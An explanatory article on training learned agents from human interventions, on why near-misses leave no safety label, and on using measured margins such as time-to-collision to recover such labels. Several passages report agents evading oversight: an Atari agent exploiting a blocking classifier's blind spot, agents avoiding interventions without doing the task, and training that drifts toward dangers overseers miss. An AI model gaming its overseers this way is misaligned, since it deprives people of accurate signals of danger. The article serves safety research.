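# Turning near-misses into training labels for learned agents

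## What is a near-miss, and why does it leave no training label?

A near-miss, or close call, is an event that caused no harm but would have if some small thing had gone differently. Aviation authorities and hospitals collect reports of near-misses because they reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt. Developers of learned agents have reason to collect them too. A learned agent is a program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, and that acts in the world, for example by driving a car, moving a robot arm or changing airline bookings. People supervise many of these agents and can stop them, and developers use these interventions as training data. If the supervisor doesn't step in and nothing goes wrong, there is no intervention to train on, however dangerous the behaviour was.

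An agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that takes in the current situation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. A log records what the agent observed, what it did and what followed. In an intervention, an overseer blocks, corrects or takes over from the agent; in vehicles, this is usually called a takeover. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) defines learning from interventions as a setup in which a person watches the agent at its task and overrides its actions when necessary to keep it out of states that may lead to catastrophe.

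In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) developed one such scheme and tested it on Atari games. At each step, the overseer sees the state *s* and the action *a* that the agent proposes. If the overseer judges *a* catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The system stores every pair (*s*, *a*) with a yes-or-no label for whether the overseer blocked the action. A classifier then learns from these labels to do the blocking itself.

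The mark on a blocked step is an intervention label, which means somebody judged the step unacceptable. A safety label is broader: it is any mark or probability that indicates how dangerous a step or stretch of a log was, whether it came from an overseer, a formula or a later reviewer. A safety label expressed as a probability instead of a yes or no is a soft label.

### A car that stops 1.9 metres short

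A self-driving car with a safety driver at the wheel is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 30 m ahead in its lane. The car travels 12 m in the 0.8 s before it responds, then brakes hard at 7 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *b* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), here 225/14, or 16.1 m. The car therefore stops after 28.1 m, 1.9 m short of the vehicle. The event lasts 2.9 s, and the safety driver does not intervene.

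To count as a near-miss in the strict sense, a logged stretch of behaviour must contain no harm and no intervention, and a stated small change must have been enough to cause harm. The braking scene contains no harm and no intervention. The small change is a longer delay: the car covers 1.9 m in 0.13 s at its initial speed, so any extra delay of more than 0.13 s ends in contact.

The outcome depends on how much delay one assumes. A response after 0.95 s leads to a bump at about 2 m/s, while a response after 1.2 s leads to a crash at about 7.5 m/s. Almost any drive would end badly if enough of it went differently, so calling something a near-miss means little unless one names the change and the harm. The 1.9 m is a safety margin, a measured distance (in space, time or required effort) between what happened and harm.

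### What the log records, and what it cannot

We can classify any stretch of log in which no harm occurred by whether the overseer intervened and whether harm would have followed otherwise. Here "otherwise" means without the intervention if there was one, and with the stated small change if there wasn't.

| | Harm would have followed otherwise | Harm would not have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer intervened | Rescue. Log: intervention, no harm. Label: unacceptable. | Needless intervention. Log: intervention, no harm. Label: unacceptable. |
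| Overseer did nothing | Near-miss. Log: no intervention, no harm. Label: none, or "safe" by default. | Routine success. Log: no intervention, no harm. Label: none, or "safe" by default. |

The two entries in each row are the same. We can tell from the log which row an event belongs to, but not which column, because the column depends on something that did not happen, which no sensor records.

Suppose a second car approaches the same stationary vehicle from 60 m away, also at 15 m/s. It too responds after 0.8 s, brakes at a gentle 2.44 m/s², and stops with 1.9 m to spare. This is ordinary driving. Yet the two drives match in everything that training from interventions uses, because neither had a takeover or a collision. The log also records the speeds and distances that distinguish them, but nothing marks the near-miss as dangerous. Because this evidence survives, there is some hope of recovering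 the missing label.

A near-miss's effect on the agent depends on how training treats steps that nobody blocked. If training uses only the interventions, the near-miss contributes nothing. The result is worse under the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, which automatically labels every step the overseer doesn't block as "safe". At ten log rows a second, the braking scene would give the classifier 29 examples labelled "safe", including eight of a car heading for a stationary vehicle at full speed with its brakes off.

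Research on when people intervene makes it doubtful that even a good overseer would catch nearly all the dangerous cases and leave the near-miss cell almost empty. *MILE* (2025), which presents a method for training robots from interventions, models the decision to intervene as dependent on what the person believes the robot is about to do and on the burden of intervening. A safety driver who expects the car to brake has a good reason to wait, and by the time the driver doubts that it will, there may be no time left to act. Saunders and colleagues' scheme requires events to move slowly enough for a person to intervene, and they slowed their games down to meet that requirement, but road traffic can't be slowed down in the same way.

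Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied the timing directly. They describe the overseer by a function *g* that gives the probability of stepping in, given the last few steps. The action that reaches the robot then follows the mixture

π′ = *g* · π_h + (1 − *g*) · π_θ,

where π_h is the person's policy and π_θ the agent's. To find out what *g* looks like in practice, they had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 logged steps. The value of the robot's action, relative to the best one available, was nearly the same at the steps where people intervened as at the steps where they did not. Progress over the preceding steps separated the two much better: people took over after the robot had stalled or slipped back.

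These tasks involved a robot fumbling, with nobody in danger, so the result may not apply to driving. If it does apply, even in part, people will tend to leave an agent alone when it moves quickly and smoothly towards a bad outcome, as the braking car did for its first 0.8 s.

An agent can avoid interventions without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) includes an experiment in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with hand-written rules for when to intervene. Both algorithms compared in the experiment learned to avoid interventions, but only one did so by completing the task.

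### Luck, recovery and later barriers

Near-misses differ in what kept the harm away, and the difference affects what label they deserve.

Sometimes the agent avoids a collision by luck. For example, the car might never detect the stationary vehicle, which happens to pull away in time. The agent did nothing to avert the collision, and nothing in that stretch of driving is worth imitating.

In the braking scene as described, the agent recovered from its own late response by braking hard enough to prevent a crash. Developers want to discourage the late response but strongly encourage hard braking when the response is late. Labelling all 2.9 s "unsafe" would be a mistake because it would also penalise the braking that prevented the crash.

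A later barrier may also catch the error. Suppose the policy never brakes and a separate emergency-braking system stops the car. That system is not an overseer, so the log contains no takeover and training gets no intervention label. The barrier may leave a trace in its own records, and if someone checks them, these cases are easier to find than near-misses where luck prevented the harm.

Real events combine the routes. The recovery relied on braking at 7 m/s², which required a road with enough grip. At 6 m/s², the car would have needed 18.75 m to stop and had only 18 m left, so it was lucky that the surface was dry. Whether emergency braking counts as a barrier or as the agent's own recovery depends on what the developers include in "the agent".

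### The same word in other fields

Other fields use "near-miss" for overlapping but different sets of events, and several of them include events that somebody did stop. (Machine learning has an older and unrelated use as well: in Patrick Winston's work on concept learning, a near miss is a negative example that differs from the concept in just one respect.)

Aviation defines its closest equivalents to a near-miss mainly by distance. *IFR-IFR Loss of Separation*, an indicator form from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, defines a loss of separation as an event in which two airborne aircraft under instrument flight rules fail to keep their required minimum distance and the air traffic service accepts at least part of the responsibility. *Separation Standards*, from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists one such minimum as 1,000 ft of vertical separation for aircraft below flight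 level 290, roughly 29,000 ft. ICAO measures severity by calculating the percentage of the required horizontal and vertical distances that the aircraft kept, then taking the higher of the two. A pair with 40% of the horizontal distance and 70% of the vertical has achieved 70% separation.

The definition includes events that someone corrected. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Separation minima infringements* (2025) gives the example of a private jet that catches up with a slower airliner ahead until the controller tells the jet's pilot to change its path. In a learned agent's log, the controller's instruction would be an intervention, and the event would belong in the top row of the table. ICAO also sorts these events by whether the controller, the pilot or neither initiated the mitigating action. Cases where nobody acted correspond to luck, and cases where the pilot acted are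 close to the agent's own recovery.

A near midair collision is a narrower event. The US regulator's guidance, the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, defines it as one in which either two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, creating a possibility of collision, or a crew member reported that a collision hazard existed. An event still counts if a pilot took evasive action, which the crew should include in the report. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2016) separates "critical" cases, in which only chance prevented the collision, from "potential" ones, in which a collision would probably have occurred if neither pilot had acted. Of 179 reports in 2015, 28 were critical and 95 potential. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, and a pilot who never saw the other aircraft has nothing to report, so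 the counts are not a reliable measure of how often pilots' actions, rather than chance, prevent collisions.

Medicine has no single definition of a near miss. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls a near miss "indistinguishable from a preventable adverse event except for the outcome", whether the good outcome was due to luck or early detection. The VA National Center for Patient Safety, which serves US veterans' hospitals, likewise counts events that "timely intervention" averted. In PSNet's example, a nurse hands one patient's pills to his roommate, who notices the mistake and does not take them.

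Under a stricter convention, that case is not a near miss. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions* uses the term only for events that did not reach the patient. It classes an almost identical case, in which a patient recognises the wrong drug and refuses it, as an incident. The Military Health System's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023) makes the same distinction and has a separate category, the no-harm event, for errors that reached the patient but caused no harm.

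So the stricter medical definition of a near miss mostly covers errors that someone or something caught, and a patient who swallows the wrong pill and is fine goes into another category. This affects what gets recorded. On the Oregon Patient Safety Commission's reporting form for pharmacies, the possible answers to *What prevented the event from reaching the patient?* are a working safeguard, the person who made the error, another member of staff, "unknown" and "other", with no option for luck. The trade magazine 24x7 reports a similar pattern from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, where researchers analysed 288 near misses from critical care in 2024 and found that nurses frequently stopped the error, often with the help of barcode scanners. Each time, someone knew about the error and could record it.

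The use of the term for software agents comes closest to the table's cell for cases that leave no training label. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that skips a check required by the company's written rules and still reaches the correct result. For instance, the agent might cancel a booking on the customer's word that it was made that morning, when the customer happens to be telling the truth. Nobody stops the agent or has any reason to complain afterwards, because the customer has the cancellation and the database is in the right state. The only sign of trouble is that the required lookup is missing from the log.

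## What does an agent learn when nobody intervened?

Overseers let most of an agent's steps pass, so any method that trains on interventions needs a rule for the steps that nobody stopped. Some methods discard those steps, while others label them safe or give them the highest available reward. Each rule depends on an assumption about how reliably people intervene when they should.

### What training methods make of unstopped steps

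The most cautious rule is to discard the steps where nobody intervened. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform. A person first demonstrated the task, then watched the drone fly and held down a joystick trigger to take over when it strayed. Only the steps the person flew went into the training data. On average, combining demonstrations and interventions took 32% less data to match the performance of demonstrations alone. The drone would learn nothing from a near-miss where nobody intervened, but it wouldn't learn that the behaviour was safe either.

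Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, consider this wasteful. If an expert is watching and doesn't take over, they argue, the expert has implicitly approved of what the agent is doing. Their method learns a cost *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a threshold *B* separates "good enough" from bad. Training then applies three penalties:

- For a step that the expert let pass, the penalty is max(0, *Q* − *B*), which pushes the cost below the threshold.
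- For the last few steps before a takeover, the penalty is max(0, *B* − *Q*), which pushes the cost above it.
- For a step that the expert drove, there is a penalty whenever some other action has a lower cost than the expert's, so the agent learns to copy the expert.

Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car making a right turn under human supervision, and compared it with HG-DAgger, an earlier method that learns only from the steps the expert drove. HG-DAgger needed 560 steps of driving to stop colliding, while the new method needed 1,120. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 against 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, whereas their method also learned from smooth driving that the expert had left alone. One turn with one expert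 is limited evidence, but it suggests that an agent can learn something useful from the steps where the expert didn't intervene.

The method depends on the expert taking over as soon as the car leaves the good-enough region, and never before. In the braking scene, where the car stopped 1.9 m short, all 29 logged steps would count as good enough. If the safety driver had taken over after 0.8 s, the first eight of those steps would have counted as bad, even though the car drove them the same way, because the method marks the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. When Spencer and colleagues varied the expert's tolerance in simulation, the agent could not learn from an expert who almost never intervened.

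*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can over time. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The penalty also affects earlier steps, because the agent learns to value each step by the rewards that follow it. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a step *k* steps before the penalised one has a value of −γ^*k*. With γ = 0.99, a step eight steps earlier has a value of −0.92, almost the full penalty.

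Luo and colleagues have a good reason for this design. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision isn't showing the car how to drive, and the car should learn to avoid such situations. But the design works only if the driver intervenes. The highest possible reward is 0, and a near-miss receives it when nobody intervenes.

One experiment tested how much the timing of interventions matters by simulating two kinds of overseer. One intervened about 95% of the time when the agent's action was worse than the overseer's own by more than a set margin, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The other intervened at random. Scores were scaled so that a reference expert would get 100. On a task of rotating a pen in a robotic hand, the agent averaged 78 with well-timed interventions and 35 with random ones. The corresponding scores were 104 and 67 for a walking robot, and 109 and 91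 for a hopping one. The agents probably learned something even from random interventions because the training data included the overseer's actions and a small set of starting examples.

### Four and a half hours of watching Atari

Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to take over the blocking from human overseers, and they tested this scheme in favourable conditions. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for about four and a half hours at the start of training. The team chose catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

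An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier did much worse. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points, so the agent gained from any death that the classifier failed to block. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could get past the classifier by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. Its death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

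A modest number of wrong labels can do a lot of damage, and some of them are hard to find. The researchers looked partly for frames where the trained classifier disagreed with the recorded label, which is a sensible way to catch isolated mistakes. But if the overseer misses the same kind of danger every time, the classifier learns to miss it too, and no disagreement reveals the error. The scheme's test for when the overseer can stop watching has the same weakness, because it compares the classifier with held-out decisions by that same overseer.

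The choice of catastrophes also made the "safe" labels more trustworthy than they would be in other settings. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point often happens hundreds of frames before the loss, when an overseer would see nothing to stop. If losing a point were the catastrophe, the log would record that mistake as safe.

Even with these advantages, Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would not scale. They estimate the time a person must spend watching as

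*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*,

where *t* is the time it takes to judge one observation, *ρ* is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 s, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, which comes to about four hours. But *ρ* was low only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, *ρ* rose to around 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents took about 100 million frames to reach all the relevant rooms, they put the time at a year or more.

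The formula assumes that the overseer catches every catastrophic action. An overseer who catches 60% of them would need to watch about 1.7 times as long to collect the same number of examples, and would mislabel the other 40% as "safe".

An agent that rarely meets danger may start trying dangerous actions again. Even after Saunders and colleagues' agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from examples that no longer appear in its training. When they stopped the agent from learning further, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. When danger is rare, an agent therefore needs a supply of old or recovered examples of it.

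### How the overseer's choices shape the labels

Let *x* stand for everything the log records about a segment of behaviour. The probability that the overseer intervened is

P(intervened | *x*) = *e*₁(*x*) · P(dangerous | *x*) + *e*₀(*x*) · P(safe | *x*).

Here *e*₁(*x*) is the rate at which the overseer stops dangerous segments that look like *x*, and *e*₀(*x*) is the rate for safe ones. With enough data, a developer can estimate the left-hand side from the log. The developer wants to know P(dangerous | *x*), but *e*₁(*x*) and *e*₀(*x*) are also unknown, so the equation has three unknowns, with P(safe | *x*) equal to 1 − P(dangerous | *x*). Suppose the overseer stops 30% of the segments of some type. The log would show the same rate whether all of them are dangerous and the overseer catches 30%, or only 30% are dangerous and the overseer catches every one and stops no safe ones.

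Developers get around this by assuming values for the two rates. Spencer and colleagues in effect set *e*₁ to 1 and *e*₀ to 0. Luo and colleagues simulate two overseers, and the better one has rates of 0.95 and 0.05 in every situation, if we take "dangerous" to mean "clearly worse than what the overseer would have done".

Suppose a log has 10,000 segments, 200 of them dangerous, and a less reliable overseer stops 120 of the dangerous segments and 80 of the safe ones. Labeling the other 9,800 segments "safe" is right 99.2% of the time, since 9,720 of them are safe, but the 80 wrong labels cover 40% of the dangerous segments in the log. Comparing totals would not reveal these errors, because the overseer stopped 200 segments and exactly 200 were dangerous.

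*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a closely related problem, using the example of judges who decide on bail. The data show whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases that defendant, and the judge may have relied on information missing from the data. Interventions hide outcomes in the same way, because nobody finds out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. The driver may also have reacted to something that no sensor recorded, such as a pedestrian's glance, in which case the overseer's rates depend on more than *x*. Near-misses pose a further problem because the log does record their outcome, but that outcome is harmless even though the behaviour was dangerous.

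The other problem is learning from positive and unlabelled data, where some positive examples carry a label and everything else is an unlabelled mixture. Elkan and Noto proposed a simple correction in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). If the labelled examples are a random sample of all the positives, then

P(positive | *x*) = P(labelled | *x*) / *c*,

where *c* is the share of positives that received a label. Applied to an overseer who never stops a safe segment, this means dividing the intervention rate by a constant *e*₁. In the example, leaving the 80 needless interventions aside, the constant is 120/200, or 0.6. Dividing 120 by 0.6 gives 200, the right amount of danger.

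The dangerous segments the overseer catches are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose the car hesitates or wobbles first in 100 of the dangerous segments and drives smoothly towards an obstacle in the other 100. The overseer stops 95 of the hesitant segments and only 25 of the smooth ones. Suppose also that the log distinguishes both patterns from ordinary driving, so any segment showing either one is certain to be dangerous.

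| | Hesitant | Smooth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous segments | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Dangerous segments that the overseer stopped | 95 | 25 | 120 |
| True probability of danger | 1 | 1 | |
| Estimated probability (intervention rate ÷ 0.6) | 1.58 | 0.42 | |
| Estimated number of dangerous segments | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The estimated total is still correct, but a probability of 1.58 is impossible, and 0.42 makes a danger that is certain look less likely than not. A developer who used these numbers to decide what to fix would spend nearly four-fifths of the effort on hesitant driving, which the overseer already catches.

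In practice, the developer wouldn't know the 0.6 either. One of Elkan and Noto's ways to estimate the constant is to average the predicted labelling rate over the labelled examples. Here that gives (95 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.25)/120, or 0.80. The estimate is too high because most of the labelled examples are of the kind the overseer catches easily. Dividing by 0.80 lowers the estimated total to about 149 dangerous segments, so the correction now undercounts them by a quarter as well as misplacing them.

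The right divisors are 0.95 for hesitant driving and 0.25 for smooth driving, but they can't be estimated from interventions alone. Someone would also have to examine a random sample of the segments that nobody stopped. If the overseer never stops a certain kind of danger, the intervention rate for that danger is zero, and dividing by a constant can't correct it.

### Which dangers people are likely to miss

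The 95 and the 25 are invented, but there is some evidence that real overseers are uneven in roughly this way. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding that people step in when a robot's progress stalls into a predictive rule. Let *V*(*s*) measure how close the robot is to completing its task from state *s*, assuming it acts as well as possible from there. The rule gives a high probability of intervention if

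*V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋ₖ) < *δ*,

that is, if the robot has gained less than *δ* over the last *k* steps, and a low probability otherwise.

They then tested the rule on data they had not used to fit it. It flagged 61% of the steps at which people intervened, and people intervened at 17.5% of the steps it flagged. For a rule based on the value of the current action, the figures were 45% and 11%. Random flagging, at the same rate as the real interventions, gave 8% on both measures. Progress is the better cue, although the value of the current action still does better than chance. Neither rule predicts interventions well, since more than four in five of even the progress rule's alarms were false.

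*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) had already presented a training method based on a similar idea. According to the paper, people tend to intervene in manipulation tasks when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck, a narrow stage of the task that it must pass through, and hand back control once it is through.

If safety drivers rely on similar cues, *e*₁(*x*) will be high for dangers that start with hesitation and low for dangers that look like good progress. The booking agent that skips a required check might look more competent than one that performs it, because it finishes sooner. A developer who trains on interventions would have many labels for clumsy behaviour and few for dangerous behaviour that is fast and smooth.

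This inference calls for caution because the participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the finding may partly reflect that criterion. They were also all familiar with operating robots remotely, and they had no crashes to prevent, whereas a safety driver presumably watches closing distances as well as progress. The study therefore gives a reason to expect that people miss danger when a robot is moving smoothly, but it doesn't show how often they miss it, or whether trained safety drivers do too. Answering those questions would take a similar experiment with real or simulated hazards, in which the researchers know which segments are dangerous.

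The same study also tested RLIF, which depends on well-timed interventions. When four people supervised several training methods on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed for one task and the 12,000 for the other. Luo and colleagues had reported much better results with a human operator, including a real robot arm that learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 100% success. RLIF's failure in the later study suggests that success with a simulated overseer is a poor guide to success with a person. It doesn't clearly refute the earlier results, because the tasks, set-ups and training budgets differed, and Teegavarapu and colleagues were comparing RLIF with their own method.

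### Avoiding interventions without avoiding danger

Suppose training works perfectly and the agent ends up with as few interventions as possible. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* sets out how much this leaves undecided. Write *d*(*s*, *a*) for the share of its time that an agent spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less, and φ(*s*, *a*) for the probability that the overseer intervenes there. The expected rate of intervention is

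*I*(*d*) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) · φ(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The possible values of *d* form a many-sided solid, a polytope, and because *I* is linear in *d*, the policies with the fewest interventions make up one of its faces. The size of that face depends on the overseer. If the overseer stops every action that differs from the best one, the face shrinks to a single point and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task perfectly. If the overseer stops only one bad action in one state, the face contains a huge number of policies, many of them useless.

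In the Lunar Lander experiment, the overseer's rule triggered an intervention only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF avoided interventions by never approaching the ground, so it failed the task. The same argument applies to dangerous behaviour. If the overseer never stops a car that drives smoothly towards an obstacle, φ is zero throughout, and policies that drive this way can lie on the same face as policies that don't. More interventions from the same overseer won't distinguish between them.

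The paper's remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from a prior policy, usually one learned from demonstrations. Among policies that avoid interventions, training then favours those that resemble the prior. With this penalty, the agent landed the craft. The method also worked in other simulated tests when interventions came late or when the overseer made random mistakes in either direction. But if the overseer has a blind spot and so makes the same mistake every time, the prior helps only if it already avoids that danger. For example, if a car's prior policy brakes late and the driver doesn't intervene, training gives it no incentive to brake earlier.

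Training may even push the agent towards the dangers that people miss. Suppose the agent in the worked example learned to stop hesitating but still drove into danger just as often. The log would still contain 200 dangerous segments, but all of them would now be smooth. At a catch rate of 25%, the overseer would stop 50 of them instead of 120, and developers who judged the car by its number of interventions would conclude that it had become much safer. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent similarly found a place to die that the classifier didn't recognise, although it exploited the classifier's blind spot and not a person's.

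## How can measured safety margins find close calls in a log?

An agent's log records the positions and speeds of whatever its sensors detected, even when an overseer missed the danger. Traffic engineers have long used such data because crashes at any one site are too rare to study directly. They calculate a safety margin for each encounter between road users and examine the encounters with the smallest margins. A developer can run the same calculations on an agent's log, even if nobody was watching at the time.

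### Three measures of closeness

Time-to-collision is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. It gives the time left before contact if both keep their present speed and direction. In the braking scene, where the car stops 1.9 m short of a stationary vehicle, the brakes come on with 18 m left at 15 m/s, so the time-to-collision is 1.2 s. It then keeps falling for a while, because the gap shrinks proportionally faster than the speed. For a car that brakes steadily at *b* and stops a distance *m* short of the obstacle, the time-to-collision at speed *v* is

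*m*/*v* + *v*/(2*b*),

and its lowest value is √(2*m*/*b*). In the braking scene that comes to about 0.74 s, when the car has slowed to 5.2 m/s and has 3.9 m left.

Required deceleration is the steady braking that would just avoid contact if the vehicle ahead kept its speed and path. It equals the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. When the brakes come on, it is 225/36, or 6.25 m/s². The car brakes at 7 m/s², slightly harder than required, so the required deceleration falls from then on.

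The times of greatest danger given by the two measures therefore differ by 1.4 s. The label belongs at the end of the late response, when required deceleration peaks, rather than in the middle of the recovery, when time-to-collision is lowest.

Post-encroachment time suits road users whose paths cross. It is the time between one leaving a patch of road and the other arriving there. If a cyclist clears the car's lane 0.6 s before the car drives through the same spot, the post-encroachment time is 0.6 s, even if neither of them slowed down or noticed the other. The braking scene has no post-encroachment time, because the car never reaches the spot where the other vehicle is standing. Abdel-Aty, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation*, note that this measure doesn't require predicting what either road user will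 do next, but that it is less valid when one vehicle is following another. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, point out that it can be calculated only once the event is over. It therefore can't be used for warnings, but it can still be used to search a log.

The simple version of time-to-collision assumes vehicles move along a single line. More elaborate versions project each vehicle's outline forward, including any turn, and find when the outlines first overlap. Salah and colleagues cite a comparison in which the one-dimensional values were off by roughly 20%, even among encounters with less than 1.5 s to collision.

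### Where to put the cut-off

Someone has to decide how small a safety margin must be to count as a near-miss. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, set the limit at 1.5 s of time-to-collision. They simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of a commercial self-driving truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, using a search method to choose errors likely to cause trouble. In 300 runs, they counted nine collisions and ten near-misses.

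Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, sorts simulated tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software into finer categories by their lowest time-to-collision. A test is a "near-crash" if that value is 0.5 s or less and there is no contact, "high-risk" if it is up to 1.0 s, "risk" if it is up to 2.0 s, and "risk-free" if it is higher.

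The table shows the results of both schemes for the braking scene and for the gentle stop described earlier, in which a car at the same speed starts 60 m away and brakes at 2.44 m/s².

| | Late, hard braking | Gentle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Final gap | 1.9 m | 1.9 m |
| Time-to-collision when the brakes come on | 1.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Lowest time-to-collision | 0.74 s | 1.25 s |
| Highest required deceleration | 6.25 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
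| Label under the cut-off of Warner and colleagues | Near-miss | Near-miss |
| Label under the categories of Zhou | High-risk | Risk |

The late-braking car is a near-miss under one scheme but falls short of a near-crash under the other. The gentle stop is a bigger problem because it is ordinary driving, yet it falls below 1.5 s while the car is creeping forwards at 3 m/s. Any car that brakes this gently and stops within about 2.7 m of the vehicle ahead will do the same, which is common in queueing traffic. Both studies chose their cut-offs for simulated tests of particular dangerous manoeuvres, so a developer shouldn't expect them to work unchanged on months of everyday driving.

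Other measures separate the two stops better. Required deceleration is nearly three times as high in the late-braking case. Abdel-Aty and colleagues also describe measures that account for how long the danger lasted. The time that time-to-collision spends below 1.5 s separates the stops only slightly, at 2.2 s for the late-braking car and 1.7 s for the gentle one. But the area between the time-to-collision curve and the 1.5 s line also reflects how far the curve falls below the line, and it is about four times as large for the late-braking car.

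Raising the cut-off catches more dangerous segments but also flags more safe ones. In the earlier example of a log with 10,000 segments, 200 of them dangerous, suppose a cut-off of 1.5 s flags 180 dangerous segments and 1,200 safe ones. Only 13% of the flagged segments are dangerous, but just 20 dangerous ones are missed. A cut-off of 0.5 s might flag 40 dangerous segments and 10 safe ones, so 80% of the flags are right but 160 dangerous segments are missed. The looser cut-off makes sense if people will check every flagged segment. If the flags become training labels without review, its 1,200 false alarms could teach the agent to avoid good driving, while the stricter cut-off would leave most of the dangerous segments labelled "safe".

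Measurement error makes it less certain which events fall below any cut-off, especially at short range. Warner and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance along the road when setting the largest perception errors their truck should have to tolerate. With 3.9 m left, an error of that size would move the braking car's 0.74 s to anywhere between about 0.53 s and 0.95 s. Storing the margin itself is therefore safer than storing a yes-or-no label. The developer can then change the cut-off later, which may become necessary if the agent learns to stay just above it.

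### From margins to the probability of a crash

A cut-off sorts events into groups but doesn't give the chance that an event of a certain kind ends in a crash. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate it. This is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, and hydrologists use it to estimate the chance of floods higher than any on record. For traffic, the method has four steps:

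1. Divide the log into blocks, such as fixed periods or single encounters.
2. Find the lowest time-to-collision in each block and put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher values are worse and zero means contact.
3. Fit a curve to these worst values.
4. Read off how much of the curve lies at or beyond zero.

The theory says that, under fairly general conditions, the worst values in large blocks follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

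*G*(*x*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

*G*(*x*) is the probability that the worst value in a block is no higher than *x*, so the estimated probability of a crash in that block is 1 − *G*(0). The location μ is roughly where the worst values cluster, the scale σ measures how widely they spread, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail shrinks. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, *G*(*x*) = exp{−exp[−(*x* − μ)/σ]}.

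Suppose a Gumbel curve fits an agent's log with a location of −2 s and a scale of 0.5 s. At the crash point, zero, (*x* − μ)/σ is 4, so the probability of a crash is 1 − exp(−*e*⁻⁴), or about 1.8% per block. For a second agent with the same location but a scale of 0.4 s, the probability is about 0.7%. Both agents have the same typical worst margin, but the second has well under half the estimated risk because its margins are more consistent.

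The shape ξ has an even larger effect. If we keep the location at −2 s and the scale at 0.5 s but change ξ from 0 to −0.2, the estimate drops from 1.8% to 0.03%. At −0.3, the curve ends before it reaches zero, so the formula gives a crash probability of zero. The events closest to contact would settle the shape, but the log contains very few of them.

Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, applied the method to sensor data that self-driving cars recorded on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, divided into 10 intersections and 18 stretches of road between them. Each recording lasts 11 s and gives positions ten times a second. At every time step, they projected each vehicle's rectangular outline up to 3 s ahead, assuming constant acceleration and steering, and looked for contact with other vehicles or with kerbs and medians. They then fed the lowest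 time-to-collision in each encounter into the extreme value model. The model's location and scale parameters could vary with conditions such as closing speed and distance, so it gives each encounter its own crash probability, which could serve as a soft label.

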